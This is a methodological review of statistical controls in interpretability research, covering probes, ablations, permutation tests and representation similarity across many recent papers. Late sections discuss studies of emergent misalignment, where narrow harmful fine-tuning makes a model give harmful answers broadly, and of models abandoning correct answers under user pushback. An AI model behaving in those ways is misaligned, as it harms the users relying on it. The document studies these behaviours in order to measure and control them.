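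*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) used a permutation test on 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 to 5, with expressions of despair at the low end and peace and compassion at the high end. Linear probes on activations from five language models explained between 63% and 79% of the variance in the scores of held-out sentences. For each model, Zhao shuffled the scores 200 times, then did the same with labels that sorted the sentences into seven ordered classes. All ten tests gave a p-value of 1/201 (about 0.005), the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

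Zhao also deleted the probe's direction and trained new probes. In Qwen2.5 3B, the share of score variance the probes explained fell from 78% to 27%. Deleting a direction fitted to shuffled scores left it at 77.6%. However, Zhao didn't match the real and shuffled directions for variance. The real one held 4.8% of the activation variance, about 100 times the uniform share in that layer, and the shuffled ones held much less, as the argument about Σ⁻¹ would suggest.

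The mismatch probably matters little here, because a newly trained probe can compensate for a change in scale. It would matter if the test measured the model's own output instead of the new probe's accuracy.

A permutation test also requires that, if there were no relation, the shuffled arrangements would have been as likely as the real one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that grouped inputs break this condition. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, shuffling across templates destroys the similarity between prompts from the same template, so the real result can beat the shuffled results for that reason alone. The experimenter should shuffle such inputs only in ways that preserve the groups.

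### Many tests at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

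An interpretability study that tests every layer, position and dimension can produce false positives by chance. The Holm correction keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below α, whether or not the tests are independent. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones count as not significant.

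For example, take four tests with α = 0.05:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.0250 | yes |
| 0.022 | 0.0250 | no | 0.0375 | yes |
| 0.040 | 0.0500 | no | 0.0500 | yes |

The third and fourth p-values are below their Holm thresholds, but the procedure has already stopped at the second. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

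The number of shuffles limits how many tests a study can correct for with Holm's method. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is just below 0.05/25, so no result can be significant if there are more than 25 tests. Zhao's 200 shuffles are just enough for ten tests, since the smallest possible p-value is 0.00498, slightly below 0.05/10. A study with 204 tests would need at least 4,079 shuffles per test.

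### Repeating the choice of layer inside the null

Suppose an experimenter computes a score at each of 32 layers and reports the best. If the scores were independent and no layer had a real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower, but no simple formula gives it. The Holm correction is still valid when layers are similar, but it can be too strict because it does not use that similarity.

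Gröger and colleagues' calibration builds the selection into the null. For two networks, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between every layer of one network and every layer of the other, and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second network, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute all the similarities and keep the new maximum.
4. Repeat the shuffle N times and compare T with the maxima from the shuffled runs.

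Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the relations between layers of the same network, so the null distribution accounts for the dependence between them. To turn the result into an effect size, Gröger and colleagues put the real maximum, T, in one list with the shuffled maxima and take the value τ that about 5% of the list exceeds. For a measure that can't exceed 1, the calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ. If T is 0.30 and τ is 0.22, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.78, or about 0.10.

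In a test of the method on artificial networks whose layers contained independent random numbers, the highest raw CKA score was greater with 128 layers than with 2, although the layers had nothing in common. Calibrating the maximum score corrected this, but calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not.

The same rule applies to every choice an experimenter makes after looking at the results, including the dimension, the token position and the extraction method. If a study reports the best of seven values of k, as *The Confidence Manifold* does, the matching null is the best of seven values of k on shuffled data. Zhao's permutation test kept layer 24 of Qwen2.5 fixed, even though a preliminary sweep had selected that layer for how well it reflected the annotations. The margin over the shuffled scores was so large that repeating the sweep on the shuffled data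 would probably not have changed the conclusion.

Repeating a search can take a lot of computation when each run requires training a subspace with DAS. With 19 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Choosing the layer and dimension on one part of the data and testing that single choice on another part takes less computation. The p-value then needs no correction for the selection, although the experimenter has fewer inputs for each step.

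### Similarity scores in small samples

Using too few inputs can inflate a similarity score even when there is no selection. In CCA, for example, the mean-subtracted responses of a layer's p neurons to n inputs span a p-dimensional subspace of an (n − 1)-dimensional space. The mean squared canonical correlation is the overlap between two such subspaces. The k/d rule therefore applies with inputs in place of coordinates, and two unrelated layers of equal size have an expected score of p/(n − 1).

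Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of linear CKA grows in proportion to d/n when d is small compared with n. A rough calculation gives a fuller formula, d/(n + d), for independent X and Y with equal variance in every direction. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖²_F is then about nd², and the denominator is about n²d + nd². If the variance is unequal, the participation ratio r replaces d.

The next table gives the chance levels for two unrelated layers with 512 neurons each. The last row is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which measures how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

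| Score | Chance level | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | p/(n − 1) | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| CKA, equal variances | d/(n + d) | 0.34 | 0.049 |
| CKA, participation ratio 20 | r/(n + r) | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Shared neighbours, ten per input | 10/(n − 1) | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Wider layers therefore look more similar at a fixed number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and equal variances, raising the width from 512 to 2,048 raises the chance level of CKA from 0.34 to 0.67. The third row suggests that this effect is weaker in layers with very unequal variances, so simulations with equal variances probably exaggerate it for many trained networks. Unequal variances don't lower the chance level of CCA, because CCA doesn't depend on the variances.

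The effect was still large enough to change a prominent finding. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when some train on images and others on text. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 1,024 image-caption pairs, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. Across these 204 pairs of networks, the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8.

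Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. For CKA, "weakens" might be more accurate than "largely disappears", since a correlation of 0.45 remains, but much of the original trend came from width and depth.

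### Comparing with an untrained network

Shuffling the labels tests whether activations carry any information about a variable, but not whether training put that information there. Random weights mix up an input without erasing it, so two sentences with different words usually produce different activations even in an untrained network.

Méloux and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. They trained sentiment probes on the layers of BERT and of 20 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing.

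The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to count as significant. A layer that beat 19 of the 20 would have a p-value of 0.095. No layer could pass a Holm correction for two or more layers, because the first threshold would be 0.025 or lower. The advantage also grew in the later layers, so a test with a few hundred copies might well detect a difference there.

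Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In a third experiment, with Pythia-160M and the locations of place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's final layers outperformed the random versions by about 25 standard deviations. This comparison measures only what those layers add to the embeddings.

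An untrained network is also a useful null for causal searches. The nonlinear alignment maps that reached 100% IIA on random weights failed this test. But a trained network may still use the variable even if it scores the same as an untrained one, because its later layers may have learned to use information that was readable before training.

### How the control changes the conclusion in H-Probes

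In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent hierarchy. Some of them also worked on the bracket study, in which random subspaces did more harm than the distance probe's subspace. In *H-Probes*, the models had to find the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree. For each layer, the researchers reduced the activations at the answer's node names to their top ten principal components, which hold about 90% of the variance in most layers. Within those ten components, they trained a probe with up to five directions for the distance between nodes and a probe with one direction for depth.

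They then deleted these directions while the model generated its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they treated the steps of the model's reasoning as the hierarchy and used random subspaces as a control. These are the drops in accuracy on problems that each 14-billion-parameter model had originally solved:

| Directions deleted | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
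| Depth | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| Distance and depth | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |
| Random | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |

The chat model's result is far outside what chance variation between problems could produce. The reasoning model's result is less clear. It had solved 364 problems, so drops of 5.49 and 2.75 points are 20 problems and 10. A sign test comparing the two ablations would give p = 0.10 if they made the model fail on entirely different problems, and p = 0.002 if the 10 were all among the 20. Deleting distance and depth together also did slightly less harm than deleting distance alone, which suggests that differences of a few problems mean little.

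On the tree task, Dawes and colleagues used a stricter control. Deleting six directions at layer 31 of the reasoning model, five for distance and one for depth, lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the top six principal components of the activations across the model's whole reasoning. Deleting the top six components of the node names' activations lowered accuracy somewhat more.

The comparison with random subspaces suggests that the probes found something special, but the comparison with principal components doesn't, because deleting any six high-variance directions might do this much harm, whatever they represent. A random six-dimensional subspace of this model's 5,120-dimensional activations holds about 0.1% of the variance on average. The top ten components hold 90%, so a random six-dimensional subspace of those components holds 54% on average. The probe's subspace must lie within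 those ten components, so even before any training on tree structure, it would on average hold hundreds of times as much variance as the uniform control.

Another of their results fits this explanation. When they raised the number of components available to the probes from 10 to 50, the probes became more accurate, but deleting their directions moved the model's logits much less. They take this to mean that the extra directions matter less causally. Alternatively, the probes' directions may have held less variance, so deleting them made a smaller change.

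The principal components are a strict control, though, since no other six directions hold as much variance. They may also contain tree structure, because they come from the tokens that name the nodes. The probes may therefore have found something even if they only match this control. A fairer test would compare the probe's subspace with random six-dimensional subspaces of the same ten components, or with probes refitted after shuffling the tree. Dawes and colleagues already shuffled the tree to check the probes' accuracy, so extending that control to the ablation would take little extra work.

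The stability check has a similar problem. Probes trained on five separate parts of the data found very similar distance subspaces, as measured by the mean cosine of the principal angles. But two random five-dimensional subspaces of the same ten-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.5 and a mean cosine of about 0.64, so the similarity has to be judged against those values, not zero. Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the best layers without held-out data, which may inflate the results.

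### Four sources of variation

A result can vary with the random subspaces in the control, the prompts, the training seed and the model. Comparing a subspace with 1,000 random ones measures only the variation among random subspaces. A low p-value means that the subspace outperforms random ones in this network on these prompts. Drawing another 1,000 doesn't test whether the result holds for other prompts or networks.

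Suppose an ablation's effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training seeds and 20 between prompts. With 4 seeds and 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average effect is

√(10²/4 + 20²/1,000) = 5.0 points.

Using 10,000 prompts leaves it at 5.0, while using 16 seeds with the original 1,000 prompts lowers it to 2.6. In Jiang's refit study, for example, the relative drop for Mamba on Parity varied by ±0.40 across four seeds. Four seeds are also too few for a sign test, because even if the effect is positive in all four, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06.

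Similarity between networks depends on their training data as well. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of two-layer linear networks that learn the same rule from separate noisy samples. Let α be the number of training examples per input dimension, and SNR the variance of the rule's weights divided by that of the noise. When α is above 1, and under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn is

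ρ = SNR/(SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

With an SNR of 1, the correlation is 0.80 for α = 5, 0.50 for α = 2 and 0.09 for α = 1.1. A different formula applies for α below 1 and gives 0.17 for α = 0.5. Similarity is therefore lowest when the training set is just large enough to determine the weights. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks trained on real data. They also found that greater similarity doesn't always go with better performance on new data.

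The only way to see the variation between networks is to train more of them. This problem is separate from the inflation of CKA in small samples, where n is the number of inputs used to compute the score and more inputs give a better estimate for the same two networks.

The 204 model pairs in the test of the Platonic hypothesis also provide less evidence than 204 independent pairs would. They combine 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models, so each language model appears in 17 pairs, and an oddity of one family affects dozens of pairs.

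### Significance and effect size

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be under the null hypothesis, which depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. It also can't fall below the test's minimum. In Zhao's tests, one model's activations explained 63% of the variance in the scores and another's explained 79%, but both had the minimum p-value, 0.00498.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, provide a clearer case. They applied Gröger and colleagues' calibration to the same 204 pairs of networks, with 500 shuffles for each pair and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The nearest-neighbour score counts which inputs are neighbours but ignores how far apart they are. You and colleagues added a weight for each shared neighbour,

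exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ),

where a and b are the rescaled distances between the two inputs in the two networks. In this formula, τ sets how much disagreement the score tolerates.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if distances differ by 1% | Weight if they differ by 10% | Average score left | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 204 of 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 204 of 204 |
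| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 204 of 204 |

At the strictest tolerance in the table, the score is about a seventeenth of its original value, yet every pair is still significant. The significance results in the last column therefore don't show whether the networks agree on distances as well as they agree on neighbours. A stricter weight always lowers the score, so the fall alone isn't evidence of disagreement. You and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on the trend with capability, which flattened as they tightened the tolerance.

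They also dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that the convergence is only local. For each network, they connected all 1,024 inputs by the shortest possible tree, which has 1,023 edges, and then counted the edges that two networks' trees shared. Unrelated trees on n inputs are expected to share a fraction 2/n of their edges, which here is about 2 edges. All 204 pairs shared significantly more than that, and the score rose with capability much as the nearest-neighbour score did. They argue that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less so in the distances between inputs.

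Both groups used the same null model, so testing against it can't resolve their disagreement. Rejecting it shows only that two networks' responses to the same inputs are related in some way. To tell what the networks share and how much, readers need to know the similarity measure and the size of the score. A paper is therefore more informative if it reports the observed score beside the null's average and 95th percentile, with an interval for variation over inputs, than if it reports the p-value alone.

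## Interpreting tests that disagree

Overlap scores, probes, ablations and patches measure different things, so their results can conflict even when every measurement is correct. A conflict usually has several possible explanations, and one or two more experiments can often distinguish between them.

| Result | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Two subspaces overlap highly, but intervening on one has no behavioural effect | They share directions with high variance that later layers ignore; the network uses one of the few directions they don't share; another component compensates | Split each subspace into shared and unshared parts and patch the parts separately |
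| Two subspaces overlap little, but have equal effects | Both contain the same small useful part; the network stores the variable twice; one patch works through a normally unused route; both edits do general damage | Remove one subspace from the other and test the remainder; ablate both together; patch the whole component |
| A probe can read the variable, but removing the probe's subspace is harmless | The task doesn't need the variable; the variable is still readable elsewhere; later components compensate | Train a new probe after the removal; if it fails, repeat the ablation with later components held at their normal values |
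| Patching works as predicted, but removal is harmless | The network has another copy; later components compensate; the patch is a larger edit than the removal | Ablate the suspected copies together; measure logit difference as well as accuracy |
| Removal is harmful, but patching has no effect | The removal inserts an abnormal value; the component is the same in both inputs; the output changes only if another component changes too | Resample the component instead of setting it to zero; choose inputs that differ in it; patch several components together |

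Overlap is an average over directions, but an effect may depend on only one of them. Suppose two 16-dimensional subspaces share 15 directions and their remaining directions are orthogonal. Their overlap is 15/16, or 0.94. If later layers read only the unshared direction of one subspace, patching that subspace transfers the whole effect and patching the other transfers none of it. If the subspaces instead share only the direction that later layers read, and are otherwise orthogonal, their overlap is 1/16, or 0.06, but their effects are equal. Removing that direction from both subspaces would eliminate both effects. If the subspaces held separate copies of the variable, each would keep its effect after the removal.

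When removing a subspace doesn't harm the network's performance, training a new probe is the easiest way to start investigating why. It would have helped with the disagreement over bracket depth.

Patching can also succeed where ablation fails simply because it moves the activation farther. Suppose a subspace adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and the other components add 0.5. Removing the subspace leaves 0.5, so the network still answers correctly. Patching it from an input with the opposite answer changes its contribution to −1, which brings the total to −0.5 and changes the answer. Ablation lowers the logit difference by 1 and patching lowers it by 2, but only patching changes the accuracy.

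The opposite conflict arises in a network that outputs h₁·h₂, where h₁ is 1 on every input. Setting h₁ to zero makes the output zero, but patching h₁ changes nothing because every source has the same value. Resampling h₁ also changes nothing, which shows that the choice of zero caused the damage. In the earlier network that answers "yes" only when a + b is above 1.5, resampling a still causes errors, and only patching a and b together can turn a "no" into a "yes".

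### Six directions for counting, one for comparing

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer-2 activations at each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages.

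The averages lie along a twisting curve in the six-dimensional subspace, even though a linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the probe's success doesn't mean the model represents the count along a straight line.

They then set the component in this subspace to zero at one early layer and, as a control, did the same with a random subspace. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. This selectivity is stronger evidence than the random control, because general damage would probably have raised the loss on other tokens too, and the control matches the count subspace's dimension but not its variance.

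They caution that other features may share the directions of a subspace found from features or principal components, so removing the subspace may remove those features too. They consider this less likely here because the count subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for other features. The small effect on other tokens also suggests this, although an average over many tokens could hide damage to a feature that is rarely active.

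Their second experiment edited the count. The last line of the prompt had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. To make the model act as if the count were c, they used

h' = h + P(μ_c − μ₄₂),

where μ_c is the average activation at count c and P projects onto the six-dimensional subspace. Editing the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

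Together, the two experiments support the claim that this subspace contributes selectively to line breaking and that changing it is enough to change the decision on the tested prompt. They don't show that the model needs all six directions. The averages also include anything else that increases with the character count, such as the number of tokens since the last break. A stronger test would repeat the edit on many prompts with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters and compare edits of rank one to six.

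In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough for a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to give the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for these numbers also form a curve, but using DAS they found a single direction at the first number's position in layer 13 that controlled the comparison. Trained on 128 examples, it had an IIA of 0.94 on 400 held-out ones.

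The scoring makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Suppose the source is (60, 10) and the base is (3, 10). After a successful patch, the model answers 3, as if the first number were the larger one. Neither run normally gives that answer, so a patch that did nothing would score zero.

The size of the training set mattered a great deal. One DAS direction, fit on only 16 examples, scored 1.000 in training and 0.688 on held-out inputs. A direction with a true accuracy of 0.688 would get all 16 training examples right only about 0.25% of the time, so the gap is almost certainly due to overfitting. The direction still did far better than no patch, so it had probably picked up part of the real representation along with incidental features of the 16 examples.

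Hindupur and colleagues also searched for this direction from a second random starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 and the same IIA. For three-digit numbers, the cosine similarity was 0.82 (an overlap of 0.67) and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80, so different directions can have similar effects.

At the second number's position, a direction trained with DAS partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number. The researchers noticed this only by looking at how the activation along that direction varied with both numbers. They used the top principal component at that position instead.

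They traced the effect further, to 12 neurons in the feed-forward parts of layers 14 and 15. When they held these neurons at their unpatched values, patching the two numbers' directions had much less effect. This makes it less likely that the patch works only through a route the network doesn't normally use.

The evidence supports the claim that a single direction is sufficient for this prompt format, meaning that it carries enough information about the first number to change the comparison. Hindupur and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the direction is necessary. To test necessity, an experimenter would remove the direction, train a new probe for the number, and check whether the model can still compare the two numbers. The result doesn't conflict with the six directions in Claude, since the models and tasks differ, and comparing two numbers may need less precision than counting characters.

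### Similarity between subspaces from different tasks

If two tasks use similar subspaces, they may share a mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" For each task, they drew 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, trained DAS on 3,584 and tested it on the other 512.

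They trained separate subspaces for the starting value (August), the offset (six) and the result (February), all at the last token. These are the IIAs at layer 18, with the inputs measured just before the feed-forward part and the result just after it:

| Task | Directions | Starting value | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 8 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
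| Hours | 14–16 | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 15–16 | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The scores are slightly optimistic because Feucht and colleagues chose the number of directions that did best on the test pairs.

They then compared the subspaces across tasks by averaging the cosines of the principal angles. The subspaces for the result became more similar around layers 16 to 20, and their similarity was well above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. This measure gives higher values than the overlap score, which averages the squared cosines.

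The random comparison may also be too easy to beat. To stabilise training, Feucht and colleagues started each DAS search inside the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. Random 16-dimensional subspaces have an expected mean cosine of about 0.05 in the full 4,096-dimensional space, but within, say, 100 principal components it would be about 0.35. Training can move a subspace away from its starting point, but some of the similarity could still come from where the searches began. Running the same search from the same components with shuffled answers would give a fairer baseline.

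Choosing subspaces with a causal method doesn't make the similarity between them a causal measure. Two subspaces could each work for their own task but overlap only in directions that neither task uses. To test whether the tasks share information, Feucht and colleagues patched between the tasks, using all the directions from both result subspaces.

Patching the subspace from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14 if the subspace holds the sum, but not if it holds February. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and it never answered with a month. Patches from sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. The subspace therefore holds an intermediate sum, not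 just the model's final answer.

The reverse patch, from addition to months, was about as accurate as the unedited model. Across all three calendar and clock tasks, at least 40% of these patches gave the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write strongly to the addition subspace. Zeroing them cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

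The results for weekdays are harder to interpret. The patched sums were consistently four higher than expected, so the researchers treated Monday as 5 when patching in the other direction. This check is reasonable because they estimated the shift from one experiment and applied it to another. But in a third experiment, which steered the model with probes trained on addition, they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

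The patches are therefore good evidence that, for months, Llama computes a sum in a form that later layers can also use in ordinary addition. The similarity score alone would not support that conclusion. Because the patch combined both tasks' subspaces, it doesn't show how many directions the tasks need to share. Patching the closest-matching directions separately from the others would show whether they are the ones that carry the sum.

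High similarity can be even less informative when experimenters choose the subspaces without an intervention. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains: code, medicine, finance and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120.

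However, subspaces for writing style overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, or about 1,025 times the same chance level. This is unsurprising, because a style such as formality changes little from one subject to another. An overlap above chance is therefore weak evidence about which representation causes misalignment. Nadaf also found that the combined subspaces for persona and style had an overlap of only 0.182, so they are mostly distinct.

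The interventions provide the evidence about behaviour. Nadaf used versions of the persona subspace at three layers and measured the share of answers that a second language model judged to be both misaligned and coherent:

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Project it out of the activations throughout training | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
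| Project it out after training | 36.0% of the misalignment disappears | −1.6% with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model at increasing doses | Misalignment rises from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Project it out of the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% without the projection |

The difference between removing the subspace during training and removing it afterwards could mean that training creates other ways to produce harmful behaviour, or that editing a finished model is a weaker intervention. Nadaf's experiments don't distinguish these explanations. A further experiment could find the subspace again in the trained model, remove any new directions as well, and test whether the rest of the misalignment disappears.

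Projecting the weight gradient failed, but this is compatible with the success in the activations, because changes in earlier layers may still alter what a weight matrix writes even when what it learns to write is restricted. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so each result can be reliably compared only with its own control.

Removing the persona subspace during training had the serious side effect of stopping the model from learning the narrow bad advice too. Its adherence to that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf notes that adherence and misalignment come from the same alignment scores, so adherence isn't an independent measurement. The model still learned harmless training data in full, but that result has the same limitation.

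For this model and training method, the results support the claims that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to develop during training and that adding it is enough to produce misalignment. They don't show that the subspace has these effects because it is shared between domains. Nadaf matched the random subspace for dimension but not for how much of the activation it contained, and used only one random draw. The study lacks a control with several random subspaces that each contain about as much of the activation as the shared one. Removing the style subspaces would test whether higher overlap predicts a larger effect.

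Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that the choice of outcome measure can change the conclusion. It compared a model trained on a fixed amount of bad data spread across four domains with a combination of the weight changes from four models, each trained on one domain. Mixed training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the combination did. But the gap between misaligned and aligned answers was 9.2 nats smaller with mixed training, because it raised the probability of aligned answers even more.

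### Whether a better probe predicts a larger effect

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer after a user objects. They tested five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user objected in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or disappointment, each with five wordings.

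Each model's direction was the average difference between its activations when it switched to a wrong answer after an objection and when it kept its answer. The average included only questions on which the model did both, under different objections. Comparing outcomes within a question keeps the direction from simply separating easy questions from hard ones.

The study set its validation criteria before data collection. A direction's AUROC on questions left out of the fit had to be at least 0.70 and exceed the mean of 20 shuffled-label results by two standard deviations. Only the models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters passed. A positive control, which separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, scored 1.000 in all eight models. This shows that the method works for an obvious difference, but not that it would detect a subtle one. A planted signal with a known AUROC, such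 as 0.70, would be more informative.

They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and measured the change in how often each model switched to a wrong answer. The smallest model was a negative control because its direction had failed the gate.

| Model | AUROC | Held-out questions | Switches before | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
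| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 (passed) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin over the gate predicts whether removing it will matter. But the interval for the failed direction includes −4.8, so the negative control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the p-value is about 0.3 for the difference between the two Qwen models and about 0.01 for the difference between Qwen 7B and Llama. The estimates also don't follow the order of the AUROCs, because the direction that failed had a larger estimated effect than the one that barely passed.

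The direction that separates switches from held answers may also partly represent the type of objection, because a simple expression of doubt changed Qwen 7B's answers more often than an emotional objection did. On questions where only one of the two caused a switch, the simple objection caused it 49 times and the emotional one 15 times.

A scan of the attention heads supports this concern. More than half of the heads in Qwen 7B's first layer passed their own thresholds, although the model can hardly have determined its response by then. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute part of the separation in the heads to surface differences between the prompts. Fitting and testing the direction within one type of objection would show how much of the residual-stream result has the same cause.

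The best-supported conclusion is that removing this direction reduced answer switching in Qwen 7B by about 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 8. The experiment needs to remove random directions with similar variance from the same model to show that the reduction came from this direction rather than from general damage. The planned ablation in Qwen 14B would test the claim about the gate, but the researchers postponed it to limit spending. They predict no effect because Qwen 14B's AUROC was 0.720, but only a narrow interval around zero would support that prediction.

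They also document five measurement problems that could create or hide a disagreement between tests:

- Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one behavioural label in ten. They therefore ran all the experiments in 32-bit.
- Counting withdrawn answers as wrong answers reversed a comparison. In Qwen 1.5B, the odds ratio for switching after emotional rather than simple objections went from 0.41 to 1.47.
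- Some wordings made models dispute the objection itself, for example by saying that they had no friends. Between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were responses of this kind.
- The software used for interventions made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of responses, compared with under 1% in the standard software. This happened equally often with and without the ablation, so it doesn't explain the null result, but the model wasn't behaving normally.
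- A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation failed for attention heads. Qwen 7B's best head scored 0.840, above the 0.821 expected from the best head in shuffled data at the 95th percentile, but below its own threshold of 0.924.

### What to report

To judge a claim about a subspace, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact model, task, layer, token position, numerical precision and intervention software;
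- how the experimenter selected the inputs, how many were for fitting and testing, and how many independent questions or templates they came from;
- how the experimenter found the subspace, its dimension and share of activation variance, and which other layers, dimensions and methods the search included;
- the formula for the edit, including the replacement value, the dose, and whether the edit stayed on during testing;
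- the outcome before and after the edit, with an interval for the change and at least one other outcome measure;
- what each control matched, how many random draws it used, and its result on the same scale;
- whether a new probe could still read the variable after an ablation, and what happened when the experimenter patched the whole layer or component;
- the results from other training seeds or models, and any planned tests that failed or that nobody ran.
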